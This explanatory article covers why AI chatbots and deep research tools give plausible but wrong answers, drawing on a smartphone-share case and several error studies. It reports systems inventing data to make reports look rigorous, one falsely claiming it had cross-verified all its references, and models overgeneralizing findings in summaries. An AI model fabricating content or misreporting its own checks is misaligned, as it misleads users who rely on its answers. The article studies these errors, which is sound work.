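# Why AI chatbots give plausible but wrong answers to expert questions

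## What is a plausible wrong answer, and how does it differ from a failed lookup?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using a language model, a system trained to predict text. They now get most simple factual questions right, such as the capital of a country or the year of a treaty. Lawyers, doctors and analysts also ask them harder questions, where a good answer depends on choosing a definition, a source or a qualification. On those questions a chatbot can produce a plausible wrong answer, which has the form, tone and detail of a good answer but is wrong or misleading. Such answers are sometimes called "answer-shaped".

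A failed lookup is easy to check. If a chatbot dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920, anyone can open an encyclopedia and find that it was signed in 1919. A plausible wrong answer can pass that kind of check, because there may be no single entry that settles the question, or several respectable sources may give different figures for what looks like the same quantity.

### How a language model produces an answer

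A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical parameters, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Further training shapes the output into helpful replies.

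Without search, the model generates an answer from only the question and its parameters, which contain no table of facts to look up. Facts that appear often and consistently in the training text tend to come out right because one continuation is far more probable than the others. When a figure appears there rarely or in several versions, many continuations may be about equally probable. The software still picks one, and the resulting sentence is as fluent as any other.

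When a chatbot uses search, its software sends queries to a search engine and places text from the pages it finds alongside the question. The model then uses that text to predict an answer, which makes recent and obscure facts much easier to get right. But the model still predicts any number in the answer, such as a percentage, the same way it predicts the words around it, unless the system runs a separate program to copy the number over.

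A deep research system goes further by running many searches on its own and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced one such product, Deep Research, on 2 February 2025. It took five to thirty minutes per request, and OpenAI promised reports "at the level of a research analyst".

### Lookup questions, underspecified questions and kinds of error

A lookup question has one agreed answer that a single source gives outright. An underspecified question leaves out something needed to fix its answer, such as which quantity, period or population the asker has in mind. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, sort the gaps into four types:

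- a missing component ("what's the capital?", with no country named);
- a word or name with several referents ("the Giants", who play football or baseball);
- an open perspective or level of detail (whether a war "broke out" politically or militarily);
- an open standard (the "best" smartwatches).

The question in their title has several of these gaps. It comes from a widely used set of test questions whose answer key gives Manchester City, so the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, Leicester City, was marked wrong. Yet Leicester City has recently played in the English division named the Championship, and Manchester City has not for many years, so the model's answer is arguably better on a literal reading. Such questions are common even in tests meant to have clear answers. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify questions, and it labelled between 16% and 53% of those in each of four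 standard test sets as underspecified. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with human labels only about three quarters of the time. When the researchers had a model rewrite the underspecified questions to close the gaps, scores mostly rose, with GPT-4o's going from 34.6% to 51.8% on one set. The rewriting model was given the answer key, so that gain is an upper bound.

A hallucination is content generated by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. An error of commission is a wrong statement. An error of omission leaves out something whose absence makes the answer misleading or harmful. Hallucinations are errors of commission, but a plausible wrong answer can contain no hallucination. It may put a true figure under the wrong heading, or give a true figure without the qualification a specialist would have attached.

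### A worked example: smartphones in Japan

In February 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, checked a sample report that OpenAI had put on its own product page to show what Deep Research could do. Evans picked it because it concerned smartphones, a subject he knew well. The request asked for "iOS and android adoption rates" in twenty countries, along with interest in language learning and growth in mobile phone use, and for advice on where to launch a translation app for the iPhone. (iOS is the iPhone's operating system; Android, from Google, runs on most other phones.)

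The report gave Japan's operating-system shares as about 69% iOS and 31% Android. A line beneath the tables attributed all the operating-system shares to "StatCounter/Statista data (2023–24)". Statcounter estimates shares from web traffic, and Statista republishes other organisations' statistics. Evans reported that Statcounter had not shown 69% for Japan "in over a year". He eventually traced Statista's figure to the research firm Kantar, whose numbers were close to the reverse, at 63% Android and 36% iOS. He then checked a Japanese regulator's report, which gave about 53% Android and 47% iOS.

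Filling the one cell in the table involved four separate questions: which quantity the user wanted, which source is fit to measure it, whether the number matches the source, and whether the source is right. Concluding that the right answer was 47% and that the model missed it by 22 points wrongly treats the request as a lookup question.

Evans pointed out that "adoption" could mean unit sales, the installed base (phones in people's hands), share of use, or share of spending on apps. In Japan, which system is ahead depends on the measure.

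| What the figure measures | Where it comes from | iOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Market share", not defined further | OpenAI's sample report | 69% | 31% |
| Phones sold to consumers | Kantar, as Evans found it | 36% | 63% |
| Phones in use | Regulator's 2023 report | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| App-store sales | Regulator's 2023 report | about 60% | about 40% |

The last row follows from sales of ¥1.59 trillion in Apple's store and ¥1.04 trillion in Google's. The user wanted to launch an iPhone app, which somewhat narrows the choice of measure. The number of phones in use probably matters most for a free app, while spending may matter more for a paid one. Android leads in phones in use and Apple leads in spending, so the sample report's basis for its advice, "Japan's iPhone dominance", is true or false depending on the measure, and nobody had chosen one. The request was also ambiguous about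 time, because its list of statistics ended with "over the past 10 years", which could apply to the whole list or only to the last item. The report gave a ten-year change for mobile phone use and a single snapshot for operating systems, without noting the difference.

A source can be accurate but unsuitable for a question because it measures something else. Statcounter counts page views, and Evans objected that iPhone owners use their phones more, which inflates the iPhone's share. The Japan Fair Trade Commission had made a similar point two years earlier in a slide summary of its findings, *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（概要）* (2023), which compared Statcounter's shares with shares of devices in use and noted that the two differ because page views per device are uneven.

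Kantar's series has a different limitation, which is that it measures phone sales rather than phones in use. Evans saw its Japanese numbers swing by up to 20 percentage points from month to month and questioned what they were tracking, since the mix of phones in use does not change that fast. *Smartphone OS market share*, from the series' current publisher, Worldpanel by Numerator, describes the figures as shares of sales over three-month periods, excluding sales to businesses. Sales can jump when a new iPhone comes out, while the phones people own change slowly. The same page lists iOS as the top system in Japan for the last quarter of 2024, although Evans found Android far ahead in the same series for a different quarter.

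**Does the number match the source?** This is the only one of the four questions that resembles a lookup. Once someone has chosen the quantity, source and month, there is one correct number, and checking it takes a minute. Evans's sharpest criticism was that even if Statcounter and Statista were acceptable sources, the model "hasn't taken the correct number from them".

That is very likely right, but it is hard to prove from the table. Evans's wording leaves open that Statcounter did show 69% at some earlier date, and the source line covers two years without naming a month. The figure was stale if Statcounter once showed it, and a hallucination in the strict sense if it never did. Either way, the report also made an error of omission by not saying that one of its two sources measured web traffic.

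A number can match a suitable source exactly and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Evans described the figure from the regulator, the Japan Fair Trade Commission, as coming from a survey of "the actual number we're looking for". The commission's two-page digest, *モバイルOS等実態調査報告書（ポイント）*, gives 53.4% Android and 46.6% iOS by device, but the commission's slides credit those shares to a 2022 white paper from the research institute of NTT Docomo, a mobile phone company. The commission's own consumer survey could not measure market share, because its sample was split evenly by design, with 1,000 iPhone users and 1,000 Android users.

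The 47% figure is still probably the best in the table for phones in use, though it was at least two years old when Evans cited it. Judging how far to trust it would require knowing how the institute drew its sample and, ideally, having a second, independent count. Evans, a specialist checking a single number with care, also credited the figure to the organisation that had republished it, which is a milder version of the fault he found with citing Statista.

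### What has changed since

This example is one cell in a table from early 2025, so it doesn't show how often current systems make errors. It comes from Deep Research as first launched, when it ran on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI warned on the same page that the tool could hallucinate facts, might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. The company has since updated the product several times, and from February 2026 users could restrict its searches to sites they trust. The Japan row was still on the page after that update.

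The four questions have held up better than the numbers. Evans argued that language models are good at working out what a person probably means and bad at retrieving an exact figure. By autumn 2026, the best models were no longer bad at retrieving exact figures, at least when they were given the data. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Indian mutual funds, which come in variants with the same portfolio and different fees. One fund returned 14.72% a year in its "Direct" version and 13.97% in its "Regular" one, so a question about "the fund's return" has at least two correct answers. When the question specified everything, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time. When the question left the version open and the data clearly labelled both, the two models also made the choice explicit in every answer that the researchers could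 score reliably.

Most models usually answered wrongly when the data held only one figure and its name was vague. In one test, the question asked for the net inflow into a category of funds, but the record contained only a number labelled "growth", which was the month's change in total assets. GPT-4.1, an older model, reported it as the net inflow, overstating the true value by a factor of 2.9. In this part of the study, which had 126 answers per model or group of models, seven of the eight models tested were wrong between 69% and 90% of the time. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 38 of 126 answers (30%) and mostly flagged the problem or asked what the user wanted.

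Yadav and colleagues use the term "frame collapse" for the general pattern in which a model commits to one interpretation of an underspecified question without confirming or stating it. The figure it gives is real and traceable, so checking the answer against its data finds no error. They designed their questions to expose this fault, and they say the study shows how such failures arise, not how often they occur in use. The Japanese example probably also involved a copying error, but this study shows that a system can do the lookup correctly and still answer a different question from the one the user had in mind.

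### Why the table gave no warning

An ordinary reader could not have told from OpenAI's sample report that the Japan row had a problem. The user had asked about "adoption", but the report gave "iOS Market Share", and only the column heading showed the change. A reader going down the column had no reason to stop there. "Market share" is hardly more precise than "adoption", but it sounds like a term with a settled meaning.

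The source line had a similar effect. It joined Statcounter and Statista with a slash, which made a measure of web traffic and a republisher of other firms' data look like one body of evidence. It also gave no month, so a reader who wanted to check the number would have had to guess which original to compare it with. The report didn't explain how anyone had collected the data, which would have helped a reader judge whether the source was reliable.

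The row also looked right. The two shares added up to 100%, and the iPhone is well known to be popular in Japan, so 69% fitted what a reader with some general knowledge would expect. The approximate sign before the figure suggested rounding, a much smaller problem than a wrong definition. The report marked some doubtful figures elsewhere as "est.", including several cells for mobile phone use and the operating-system shares for Turkey. Those labels probably made the Japan figure more misleading, since a reader who sees some estimates labelled will take the unlabelled figures as firm.

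OpenAI's page set the report beside GPT-4o's answer to the same request to show what the new tool improved on. GPT-4o's answer began by warning that compiling the data was "challenging due to data limitations". It gave no percentage for Japan and left the country off its list of recommended markets. The Deep Research report gave a percentage, omitted the warning and named Japan first.

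## What kinds of error do experts find in these answers?

Evans could see what was wrong with the Japan row because he knew the smartphone market. Since then, research groups have had specialists check many more answers and have classified the errors they found. Three of these classifications, from 2025 and 2026, each cover a different kind of output: short answers about a scientist's own papers, single sentences from deep research reports, and whole reports.

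### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists, mostly from NASA's Langley Research Center, who wrote questions about their own published papers. These scientists know what their papers found and which point mattered most, so they can catch faults that a reader with general training in the field would probably miss.

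In the first stage, two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers. One works on aeroacoustics, the study of noise from aircraft, and the other on ways of finding flaws in materials without damaging them. A system built on a language model answered the questions, and the scientists wrote feedback on each answer. They and a model developer then gave the feedback short labels, such as "lacks detail", and the whole research team merged the labels into broader categories. In the second stage, ten more scientists each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers and commented aloud as they read the answers for the first time. All seven categories from the first stage came up again, along with three new kinds of hallucination.

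The finished schema has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting faults and system failures. A single answer can show several patterns. Most of the 188 questions required more than looking up a fact. The system had to assess evidence, compare methods, put work in context or draw out practical implications for 106 of them, while 24 called for a technical detail and nine for confirming or denying a fact.

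The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model released in December 2023. The researchers chose it because some laboratories cannot send documents to an outside company, and because they could inspect each step and see where an error arose. The system worked from at most 60 sentences retrieved from the papers, and it could not read figures. A current model can take in a whole paper with its figures, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of error current systems make than to how often they make them. Invented page numbers and overlooked tables have probably become rarer. Misread questions may not have, since Yadav and colleagues found a related fault in much newer models.

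Some of the incorrect answers were right in general but wrong in a detail. The system said, when asked about a set of test results, that a simulation's wave speeds differed from theory by less than 2% and from experiment by as much as 16%. The paper gave differences from 1% to 14%. Another answer described a method more or less correctly but replaced two of the paper's mathematical symbols with others, so anyone who used its equations would have made errors.

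Hallucinations did more damage when a later part of the answer built on them. One scientist asked how a simplifying assumption would affect "BVI noise" at high frequencies. BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, in which a rotor blade meets the swirling air shed by another blade. The system expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a mathematical term whose initials do not match. It then discussed the monopole terms of the noise model, which deal with air that the blade pushes aside, although BVI noise belongs to the dipole terms, which deal with forces on the blade. The explanation was internally consistent, and a reader from outside the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

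Other hallucinations were cruder. The system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. It also defined a diffractive optic as an element that changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion", which leaves out diffraction, the process such a device depends on.

Some answers in the study were incomplete. In one case, a scientist asked how the team had conducted shakedown testing (trial runs before regular use) of a microphone array. The answer gave a place and a year and said that only eight of 185 microphones needed replacing. The scientist called it "accurate but incomplete". It left out the first and main shakedown test, and most of the lessons for improving the array came from testing it did not mention.

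Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish incompleteness from incorrectness for this reason. An answer can have either fault, both or neither, and each fault needs a different remedy. Checking figures and citations helps with a wrong answer, but an incomplete one needs further questions, and the user has to know what to ask about.

When questions spanned several papers, experts most often complained that the system summarised each paper separately without connecting them. It also sometimes mixed up the papers. One answer described "a central theme in all three papers" when there were four, and used material found only in the fourth.

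The system failures include false claims that the papers do not contain an answer, which are easy to mistake for honesty. The prompt told the model to admit when the answer was missing, and several scientists praised it for doing so. But it also replied that the type of microphone architecture was "not explicitly stated" when the whole purpose of the paper was to explain that architecture.

Hallucinations were a minority of the errors, and their share was highest, at 15%, for questions that asked for a critical evaluation. For questions about methods, incorrect and incomplete answers together made up 59% of errors. Because the model is old, these figures are mainly useful as a warning that checking only for invented facts would have missed most of the errors the scientists found.

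### What the experts labelled and what the developer labelled

In the first stage, the scientists, who know the subject, and the developer, who knows the technology, used 49 distinct labels between them. They shared 20, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists.

The developer's labels mostly described mistakes in handling text and data, such as a missed table, a wrong equation or an irrelevant sentence number left over from the system's internal format. The scientists' labels had more to do with the effect on a reader. They included "misleading due to minor omission", "misleading in important way", and labels for vague or inconsistent answers. The scientists also recorded merits, with labels such as "accurate" and "thorough", while the developer's only positive label was "no issues".

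The developer labelled the microphone answer "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing". The scientist labelled it incomplete and chronologically faulty, because the missing test came before the one described. Both recognised an omission, but only the scientist specified what kind of thing was missing.

The counts are weak evidence of a general divide. There was one developer and there were two scientists, so some of the difference may come down to individual habits. Some of it is also wording: the developer's "referenced wrong equation or math symbols" is close to the scientists' "incorrect notation". A further limitation works in the other direction. The developer was labelling the scientists' written feedback, which already explained what was wrong with each answer, and would presumably have found fewer of the faults from the answers alone. (A later section covers how many errors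 the scientists themselves noticed.)

When the team merged the labels, it dropped "misleading", reasoning that this is a consequence of an error rather than a kind of error. This makes the classification tidier but loses information about severity, because an answer that lacks a trivial detail and one that lacks a vital detail can carry the same label.

The scientists also didn't always agree about what counts as a fault. Some wanted full technical detail, and others called the same level of detail wordy. The researchers accepted some unexpected readings of a question as legitimate, but not all. One scientist asked how a team had "reconciled" the differences between simulated and real-world data, meaning how it had put the two into comparable form. The answer described improvements to the simulation, and the researchers counted this as an error. The question was arguably underspecified, although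 a colleague would have understood what the scientist meant.

### Errors at each stage of a research report

A deep research system has to find its own sources, which gives it more ways to go wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a test for software that checks the reports these systems write. To list realistic errors for the test, they first tried to verify a set of reports themselves. They sorted the errors they found into 22 types, grouped by whether the error arises in collecting evidence, analysing it, or generalising from it.

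They then recruited doctoral students in five fields, including public health, education and environmental engineering, to check reports on questions from their own research. The reports came from OpenAI's and Google's deep research products and from an open system, all from 2025. The students checked each sentence against the wider literature as well as its cited source, and failed it if any part was wrong. Excluding errors that the researchers had planted to test the checkers, 27.0% of the sentences in the final test set lacked support. The sample favoured important claims and claims that an automatic checker had doubted, so the share in a whole report would probably be lower.

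One report stated that, in the PILLAR trial's 2024 findings, 75% of participants in the United States preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to a daily pill. The press release it cited mentioned neither the trial nor the 75% figure. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the claim would have seemed reasonable to someone who knew the field.

**Analysing.** A report on language learning gave a correlation of 0.798 between positive emotions, such as hope and enjoyment, and engagement in class, and added that negative emotions reduced participation. The figure did appear in the study, but the report described it wrongly, as happened with some of the figures in the previous section. The study had combined emotions about achievement into one measure, without separating positive from negative.

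A second analysis error concerned benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to test models. A report stated that a system called DeepResearcher had used "multi-hop" sets, whose questions require combining several facts, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. DeepResearcher had used all three, but researchers generally treat Natural Questions as a set of single-step questions. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues' checking software passed the sentence because it confirmed the names of the sets but overlooked their description as multi-hop. A human specialist caught the error, which is small but would matter to a reader who wanted evidence about multi-step reasoning.

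Some answers overgeneralize, stating a conclusion more broadly than their source does. One report on construction scheduling called reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, "the most promising approach" for unpredictable conditions. Recent reviews did describe it as promising, but there was little systematic comparison with the alternatives, and the checker marked the claim as inconclusive. This group of errors also includes "conditional collapse", in which a report drops a qualifier such as "in low-resource settings", and "single-study certainty", in which a report presents the result of one small study as a general truth.

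One further case fits none of the 22 types well. A report wrongly stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. It accurately repeated the paper it cited, but that paper had misdescribed the researchers' work, which used existing language models and trained no new ones.

Judging one sentence at a time also limits what this method can find. The list includes errors of omission, such as "omitted counter-evidence", but a checker has no sentence to mark when a report leaves out a subject altogether.

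### Failures of whole reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates whole reports. The team, led from the Chinese phone maker OPPO, first built a benchmark called FINDER from 100 existing research tasks. Seven specialists rewrote the tasks to specify details such as length, scope and format, and added 419 checklist items that a good report should satisfy. For example, a task on Warren Buffett and two other investors required traceable sources such as annual reports or shareholder letters. The systems tested, all from 2025, met between 45% and 72% of the items.

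From about 1,000 reports, the team then developed DEFT, a classification with 14 types of failure. Specialists had a smaller part than in the other two studies. Five language models proposed the first labels, and software and further rounds of model coding cut these to 51 concepts. Three human experts then labelled samples and refined the definitions until 14 categories remained. The team tested the categories on 36 records from two further systems and found no failure that needed a new one. Experts and a language model applying the categories to those two systems agreed well, with average scores of 0.82 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

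DEFT places 28.1% of failures in reasoning, 33.1% in retrieval and 38.8% in generation, the stage at which a system writes the report. (The paper's introduction gives "over 39%" for generation, but its figures for the individual types add up to 38.76%.) These are shares of all the failures counted, so they do not show how likely a report is to contain one. They also pool very different systems. The researchers turned each system's failure count *E* over the 100 tasks into a score, 100 × cos(π*E*/200), and reversing that formula recovers the counts:

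| System | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the fewest reasoning failures of the three but by far the most generation failures, which suggests that a system can interpret a request well and still write an unreliable report.

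The most common type of error, accounting for 19.0% of failures, is "strategic content fabrication", meaning invented methods, data or cases that make a report look rigorous. In the task on investors, Kimi K2's answer included a supposedly audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023 for the family fund of Duan Yongping, a Chinese investor. Detailed results for a private investor like Duan are not generally public, so Zhang and colleagues judged that the figure was probably invented. The researchers examined the systems' output and had no direct evidence of intent, so their method can't establish that the fabrication was "strategic".

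The tasks probably encouraged fabrication as well. One asked for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which a system that can only search the web and write cannot conduct. Another asked for a research paper of at least 6,000 words with its own methodology and results. A good response would have stated what the system could not do, and many systems did not do this. But ordinary requests encourage fabrication less, so the 19.0% is a poor guide to everyday use.

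Other failures look more like mistakes an analyst might make. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had to estimate the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts that carry current from an overhead line to an urban train. It assumed six replacements a year, a figure from a genuine 2017 report on high-speed railways rather than urban ones. It also cited a 2023 paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou Metro but did not use it to adjust its model.

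In another case, a user asked a system for original research papers on AI in psychotherapy, excluding reviews and commentaries. The system returned 24 references with a statement that it had cross-verified all of them. Several links led nowhere, and some of the papers that did exist were reviews or commentaries.

### How the classifications fit together

The three groups worked separately and categorized errors differently, so the table below matches their categories only approximately. The percentages come from DEFT and show each category's share of all failures.

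| Kind of error | Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail, or source misread | Incorrect answer | Numeric distortion; semantic or entity swap | No separate category |
| Invented content | Hallucinations | Fabricated source | Strategic content fabrication (19.0%) |
| Claim credited to the wrong source, or source not checked | Reference confusion; source confusion | Mis-sourced evidence | Verification mechanism failure (8.7%) |
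| Needed material not found | Retrieval failure | Out-of-date source; biased sampling | Insufficient external information acquisition (16.3%) |
| Unsuitable source or figure | No separate category | Contextual mismatch | Information handling deficiency (2.3%); information representation misalignment (2.9%) |
| Important content left out | Incomplete answer | Omitted counter-evidence; cherry-picked synthesis | Lack of analytical depth (11.1%); limited analytical scope (0.9%) |
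| Question misread or replaced | Question interpretation | No separate category | Failure to understand requirements (10.6%) |
| Sources badly combined | Synthesis issues | Cross-study conflation; over-aggregation | Information integration failure (2.9%); structural organization dysfunction (2.3%) |
| Claim broader or firmer than the evidence | No separate category | Over-scope leap; hyperbolic statement; conditional collapse | Deficient analytical rigor (4.3%) |
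| Poor form or padding | Formatting issues | No category | Content specification deviation (10.7%); redundant content piling (2.5%) |

DEFT's remaining type, "rigid planning strategy" (5.6%), has no row because it describes how a system went about its work. For example, one system failed to reach the databases its plan relied on but still filled in every planned chapter.

Most of the gaps in the table follow from what each group examined. The NASA scientists asked about particular papers, so the system could not choose the wrong source and had fewer chances to stretch a finding beyond those papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that social scientists might want to add a category for unjustified generalization from samples. Checking a report sentence by sentence, as in *DeepFact*, is unlikely to reveal that it answered the wrong question, because each sentence can still be true. A judge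 of whole reports has less reason to record one wrong percentage than a missing required table.

Invention, omission and poor combination of sources appear in all three columns, even though the systems ranged from a small model answering questions about a few papers to commercial products searching the web. These errors are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one system. The studies are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because every system they tested dates from 2025 or earlier.

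### Answers that contain no false sentence

Several of these errors can occur in an answer that is entirely true. The clearest example is what Martin-Boyle and colleagues call question redirection, in which the system answers a related question instead of the one asked. A scientist who asked how diffractive optics are made got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." Another asked for the results of an experiment on an actuator, a device that produces movement, and got an accurate statement of what its designers had hoped to achieve. A hurried reader could easily mistake those goals for results.

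Omissions work in a similar way. When a scientist asked how a team had characterised its microphones before using them, the system correctly listed four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, distortion and noise floor. It left out the frequency and sound level used for calibration, the equipment, and the conditions required for the noise test. The measured values depend on those conditions, so the scientists considered the bare list misleading even though every item on it was right. (The next section deals with how often models leave out essential facts and qualifiers.)

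An accurate report can still mislead through what it omits or emphasises. It may describe a favourable trial correctly but fail to mention a larger analysis that found no effect. It may also highlight a large relative gain when the starting rate was tiny. *DeepFact* gives the example of a "50% gain in recall" that was a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

DEFT also includes answers that leave out necessary material. When o3 Deep Research was asked for a complete engineering design for a system to isolate precision equipment from vibration, it described the hardware and the choice of sensors but left out most of the rest, including how the parts would work together. Checking the hardware section line by line would not have revealed that the design was incomplete.

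A reader who checks only what these answers say will accept all of them, because noticing that a test is missing or that an answer addresses a different question takes some idea of what a full answer should contain. One of the NASA scientists worried that someone who had not read a paper closely would have no way of knowing that the system had skipped an important section.

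## How do qualifiers and essential facts go missing?

Overgeneralization or omission can make an answer misleading even when each sentence looks sound. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, overgeneralization in summaries of scientific papers and omission in medical advice.

### How a summary broadens a finding

The largest study of overgeneralization comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected 4,900 summaries. Of these, 4,300 condensed abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 condensed full-length medical articles. Two specialists then checked whether the results stated in each text included any of these broad claims:

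- a generic, meaning a present-tense claim about a whole category with no "some", "many" or "75%" attached, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people studied;
- a recommendation, where a more cautious text would only describe what happened.

One of the originals reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table restates the trial's conclusion in simpler words and then broadens it in stages. The fourth version is close to what Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B produced. The second, third and fifth are illustrations.

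| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| In young people with type 2 diabetes, 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week was better than placebo at improving blood-sugar control over 26 weeks, with no effect on body-mass index. | Nothing: this is the trial's conclusion |
| Dulaglutide was better than placebo at improving blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. | The dose, the duration and the lack of effect on weight are gone |
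| Dulaglutide improves blood-sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. | The past tense becomes the present, which makes the claim generic, and the placebo is gone |
| Dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes. | A verdict replaces the measured result and adds a claim about safety |
| Young people with type 2 diabetes should take dulaglutide. | The description becomes a recommendation |

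Numbers disappear in a similar way, as when "three quarters of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve". Under the study's method, the second version in the table would not count as an overgeneralization, because it is still in the past tense. The method therefore misses some lost qualifiers, such as the dose and duration, which a doctor would want.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. Most models' summaries contained one much more often, as these results for some of the models show:

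| Model | Broad claims, simple request | Broad claims, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared model summaries of the full-length articles with specialists' summaries of the same 100 articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they made broad claims. Summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek made broad claims more often than the specialists' summaries, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

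An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high for the models, not that they made broad claims nearly five times as often. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the table, ChatGPT-4o's 65% gives odds of 1.86, and the abstracts' 20% gives odds of 0.25. The ratio of those odds is 7.4, although 65% is 3.25 times 20%.

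The paper reports that none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts, and it recommends Claude for summarising science. The case for this is good for Claude 2, reasonable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 40%, twice that of the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which the paper counts as significantly different from the abstracts. The p-values (the chance of a difference at least that large if there were really none) were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Neither met the planned threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

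Telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" raised the overall odds of a broad claim by a factor of 1.90. DeepSeek's rate of such claims nearly doubled, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording, so the result is a reason not to rely on such an instruction but weak evidence about instructions in general.

Temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable token, had a larger effect. At temperature 0, where the software nearly always picks the most probable token, the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. Most people use chatbots through websites or apps that do not let them change this setting.

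### Is a broader summary a worse one?

The main objection to this study is that it treats every departure from an abstract's wording as an error, so it cannot separate exaggeration from fair inference. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an essay on the paper, points out that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific article. Authors generalize far more freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this objection, since they did not judge whether any broader claim was justified.

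The objection is weaker than it appears. Of the 200 abstracts, 54% already contained a broad claim, so the standard was not uniformly strict. The *Journal Watch* writers also interpreted research for working doctors without broadening the findings significantly. But they were specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might well have generalized more.

Grawitch has a stronger point about severity, because the coding gives the same weight to very different changes. One abstract said that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain type than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which few readers would call a distortion. Another abstract said that surgeons could safely and successfully perform a procedure on patients at risk of losing a leg. DeepSeek called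 it "a safe and effective treatment option", although surgeons can perform an operation successfully without it helping the patient.

The most worrying change, turning a description into a recommendation, was also the rarest. Given the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics into 51 of 200 summaries, the present tense into 41 and recommendations into five, and it removed a recommendation from seven. The paper gives this breakdown only for the four older models, and all four removed recommendations slightly more often than they added them when given the simple request.

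Whether a change of tense matters depends on how readers respond to it. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to everyone. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also answered the questions, 50 times each.

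Past-tense conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics across all the groups, so tense moderately affects what readers conclude. Laypeople still took past-tense claims to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so writing a summary in the past tense would not fully protect lay readers from overgeneralizing.

Overall, biomedical researchers rated the conclusions 0.48 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points less. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points more widely applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points more. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that the caution comes from knowing the field rather than from advanced education in general. A specialist may therefore write "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and expect colleagues to infer the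 limits, but most other readers will not infer them.

When asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often saying it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. These survey answers don't show how either model summarises a paper.

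### Certainty in newer models

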